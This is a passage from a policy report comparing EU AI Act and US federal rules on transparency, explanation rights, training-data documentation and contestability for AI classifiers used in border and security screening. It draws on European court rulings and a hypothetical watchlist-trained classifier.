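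The European Commission's *Article 86* separately gives affected people the right to a clear explanation of a listed system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation relies on the system's output for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other EU or national laws can restrict this right, and such restrictions are likely to matter most in security cases.

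### What applies now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from someone's profile or personality | February 2, 2025 |
| Right to an explanation | August 2, 2026, but open to dispute |
| Data and documentation duties for new Annex III systems | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
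| The same duties for public authorities' existing systems | August 2, 2030 |

The 2030 date predates the amendment, which lets more systems benefit from it. An authority that starts using a border classifier in November 2027 could run it until August 2030 before meeting the data rules, provided nobody significantly changes its design. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also lists a December 2030 deadline for older AI components of the EU's own large border and police databases. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says the Act will take full effect in 2028, but some of the systems most relevant to this report will have longer to comply.

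It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the article that makes Annex III systems high-risk. An agency could therefore argue that no such system is legally high-risk yet, and a traveller could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The agency has a stronger argument if its system is already in use, because the Act generally exempts older high-risk systems until someone significantly changes them or the 2030 deadline arrives. It would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

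Two other amendments affect audits. A new Article 4a lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias, under strict conditions. This would make tests like the one that exposed bias in Amsterdam's model easier to run, but it does not require them for systems outside the high-risk category. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must now request documents under the Act through the regulator that enforces it, which adds a step. However, the regulator must obtain the documents from the developer or user if necessary, and these bodies keep any powers they have under other laws.

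Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the 2026 amendment did not change the contents of Annex III. The amendment therefore loosened the rules mostly by delaying them.

### What European judges have required

Several rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, already give people some of what the Act does not.

In October 2001, a UN Security Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. The EU copied the listing and froze his assets. In 2008, the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze because the EU had not told him the grounds or given him a chance to answer them. The EU then sent him a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept him on its list.

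Kadi won again in 2013. The court held that if a listed person disputes the reasons, the EU authority must show that they are well founded, and the person does not have to prove that they are not. At least one reason must be specific, supported by enough evidence and sufficient to justify the listing. The judges found that every allegation against Kadi was either too vague or lacked evidence to answer his detailed rebuttals.

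*Kadi* is the closest European law comes to a duty to prove that a label is right. It also concerns inherited labels, since the EU could not defend its own listing just by pointing to the UN's. But the duty arises only when someone challenges a listing, so it would not lead anyone to check the rest of the list.

In *ZZ* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a government refusing someone entry on security grounds may withhold evidence if disclosing it would harm security, but must always tell the person the essence of the grounds. ZZ, a French and Algerian national, had lived in Britain for about 15 years with his British wife. Britain refused to let him back in on security grounds in 2006, and a tribunal dismissed his appeal largely for reasons it gave only in a secret judgment. His special advocates could not discuss the secret evidence with him.

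That would have helped the man in *Kashem* who was told only of "concerns" about a trip to Yemen, although judges could still disagree about how much detail the essence requires. ZZ's right came from EU rules on free movement, which protect EU citizens and their families. In 2020, the court extended part of the idea to visa applicants. A country that refuses a visa because another country objects must name that country and the specific ground, and give the essence of the reasons where appropriate. But the applicant has to challenge the substance of the objection in the country that made it. This is at least clearer than in *Wagafe*, where USCIS could rely on another agency's information without telling the applicant.

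The next ruling, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), dealt with automated screening. A Belgian human-rights group had challenged the collection of airline booking data. Under an EU directive, police units compare these data with databases and with preset criteria, such as suspicious travel patterns. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, staff reviews found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks were false matches.

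The court also held that criteria set in advance cannot come from self-learning systems that may change the criteria or their weights without human review. The judges worried that it might be impossible to explain why such a system had flagged someone, which could leave that person without an effective way to challenge the result.

It is less clear whether police could use a classifier that learns from old cases and then stays fixed. The police could argue that a person approved the final version and that it no longer changes itself, and the court's wording favours this view. Critics could reply that a fixed model with thousands of weights is just as hard to explain as one that keeps learning, which fits better with the court's reasons. Even a model with ten readable rules could have learned them from bad labels.

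*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled the customer to an understandable explanation of how the company had used the personal data to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the score may help. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see.

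The customer could use such an explanation to spot a wrong address or a debt that belongs to someone else. The explanation would not show whether the people labelled "defaulted" in the training data had really defaulted. An article published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may add little in practice because the GDPR already provides a similar right. But that right is weaker in policing, where a separate directive governs personal data and lets authorities withhold more.

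### US rules for federal agencies

In the United States, the main rules for government AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. Its current memorandum, M-25-21, is dated April 3, 2025, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025). It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

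The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists seven minimum practices for high-impact AI systems. Agencies must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and take account of feedback. They had 365 days to comply, until April 3, 2026. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice but must make the waiver public. According to the National Law Review, an agency must stop or pause using a high-impact system that does not comply.

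The impact assessment must document data quality, as noted in a summary by FairNow, a compliance company. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains that agencies should offer timely human review to people harmed by a high-impact decision, without burdening them unnecessarily. The memorandum's instructions to agencies do not themselves give anyone a right to sue.

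The 2025 memorandum replaced one from 2024 and merged its separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one, as ML Strategies describes. It still requires testing, impact assessments and appeals. The most important loss for contestability is the 2024 instruction that agencies notify people harmed by rights-impacting AI, which is not among the seven practices in the new memorandum. A right to appeal is much less useful to someone who doesn't know that a classifier was involved.

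Neither version covers AI used as part of a national security system, which broadly means a system for intelligence or military work or one that handles certain classified information. OMB (2024) explained that the president's executive order had reserved those systems for a separate memorandum, and added that it "strongly believes" the risks of AI in them must be managed. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes that the companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, also has a national-security exception.

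The White House issued the separate rules in October 2024, in its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework banned some uses of AI and set minimum practices for others it called high-impact. The high-impact uses included classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist to inform decisions such as whether to let them into the country. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, which left the framework's future uncertain.

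### One border classifier under both sets of rules

Suppose a border agency trains a classifier on records of 100,000 past travellers, 1,000 of whom are labelled "security risk" because they were on a watchlist. The classifier scores everyone who arrives, and officers question people with high scores. The European Commission gives almost the same example of a high-risk system, a score based partly on travel patterns and watchlist matches.

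Assume that the EU duties are fully in force and that the American version is not part of a national security system.

| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the training data | Technical file, including provenance and labelling procedures | Impact assessment, including data quality |
| Who can inspect it | The regulator, which can also examine the training data | The agency, and OMB on request |
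| What the public sees | Very little, because the register entry for border systems is not public | An entry in the agency's AI inventory, and any waivers |
| What the traveller can demand | An explanation of a significant decision, unless another law restricts it | Human review or an appeal |
| Evidence behind the 1,000 labels | No specific duty to collect it | No specific duty to collect it |

If an EU border agency develops the system itself, the technical file stays on its premises, and only regulator staff with the right security clearance may read it. The regulator must be independent, and is often the national data protection authority. That independence is an advantage over the American arrangement, in which an agency mostly reports on itself. The regulator's access covers the classifier's documents and data, but the informant's report behind a label may be in an intelligence agency's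 files, which the Act does not let the regulator see.

Suppose the program gives a high score to Nadia, an engineer who has never been on a watchlist, because her trips resemble those of listed people. If officers only question her for ten minutes, a European agency may say the effect was too small to require an explanation. If they refuse her entry, she has a much stronger claim to one. The agency might then tell her that the system gave heavy weight to her two trips to Turkey, and she could show that one of them never happened.

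But Nadia cannot contest the labels of the 1,000 people she resembles. If 300 of them should never have been listed, her score may depend on those wrong labels, and neither she nor the officer would know. *Kadi* and *ZZ* are less useful to her than to a listed person, because both rest on the premise that the government has grounds for suspecting the individual, and the classifier's score contains no specific allegation against her.

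In the United States, she could ask for human review if she learned about the score, but a reviewer who sees the same score and travel history may reach the same result. She could also complain through TRIP, which would usually neither confirm nor deny that she was listed.

The developer might record that the labels came from the interior ministry's watchlist on March 1, that the standard was reasonable suspicion, that staff removed duplicates, and that the developer could not see the underlying evidence. All four statements could be true even if 30% of the labels were unsupported.

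It is debatable whether that file would satisfy Article 10. The developer could argue that it corrected every error it could find, and that "to the best extent possible" can't require more. A strict regulator could answer that Article 10 also requires developers to identify data shortcomings that prevent compliance and say how to address them. The regulator might argue that if nobody can check the labels, the developer should arrange an independent review or use different labels.

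The strict reading fits the article's purpose better, since otherwise labels from the most secretive sources would be subject to the lightest duty to find errors. But the text does not clearly require a review of the evidence or set a maximum error rate. Until a regulator or court decides, developers have an obvious reason to choose the easier reading.

Corrections raise the same problem. If one of the 1,000 people wins a case like Kadi's, the government must remove that label from the list, but Article 10 does not expressly require the developer to retrain the classifier. Removing one label may change few scores. But if all 300 unsupported labels were removed after an audit, the old classifier would still be based on a list the government no longer accepted.

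### Should security agencies be exempt?

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The official reasons, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, are that EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that such work has its own operational needs and national rules. Agencies can also argue that suspects might learn how to avoid a classifier, and that foreign partners might stop sharing intelligence if a regulator could read what they share.

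These are serious reasons not to publish the training data, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from an inspector with a security clearance, as the Act's own rules for border agencies show. An inspector could still leak information about an informant, but agencies already accept that risk when they share classified evidence with judges and inspectors general.

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou thinks the Act's exemption arguably conflicts with a 2020 Court of Justice ruling. The Court held that the national-security exception covers only activities carried out purely by the state, but the Act's exemption applies whether a public or private body does the work. A court would have to settle whether the two conflict. Vogiatzoglou adds that data protection law still applies when an agency obtains personal data from, for example, an internet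 company, and that European human-rights law has no general exemption for national security.

The exemption does not cover a system that serves both national security and ordinary border control, so a company that sells to both kinds of customer may have to build two versions. The exemption still affects labels, because an intelligence agency can compile a list under the exemption and give it to a border agency that must comply with the Act. The border agency must then document the data, though it may have no right to see the evidence behind it.
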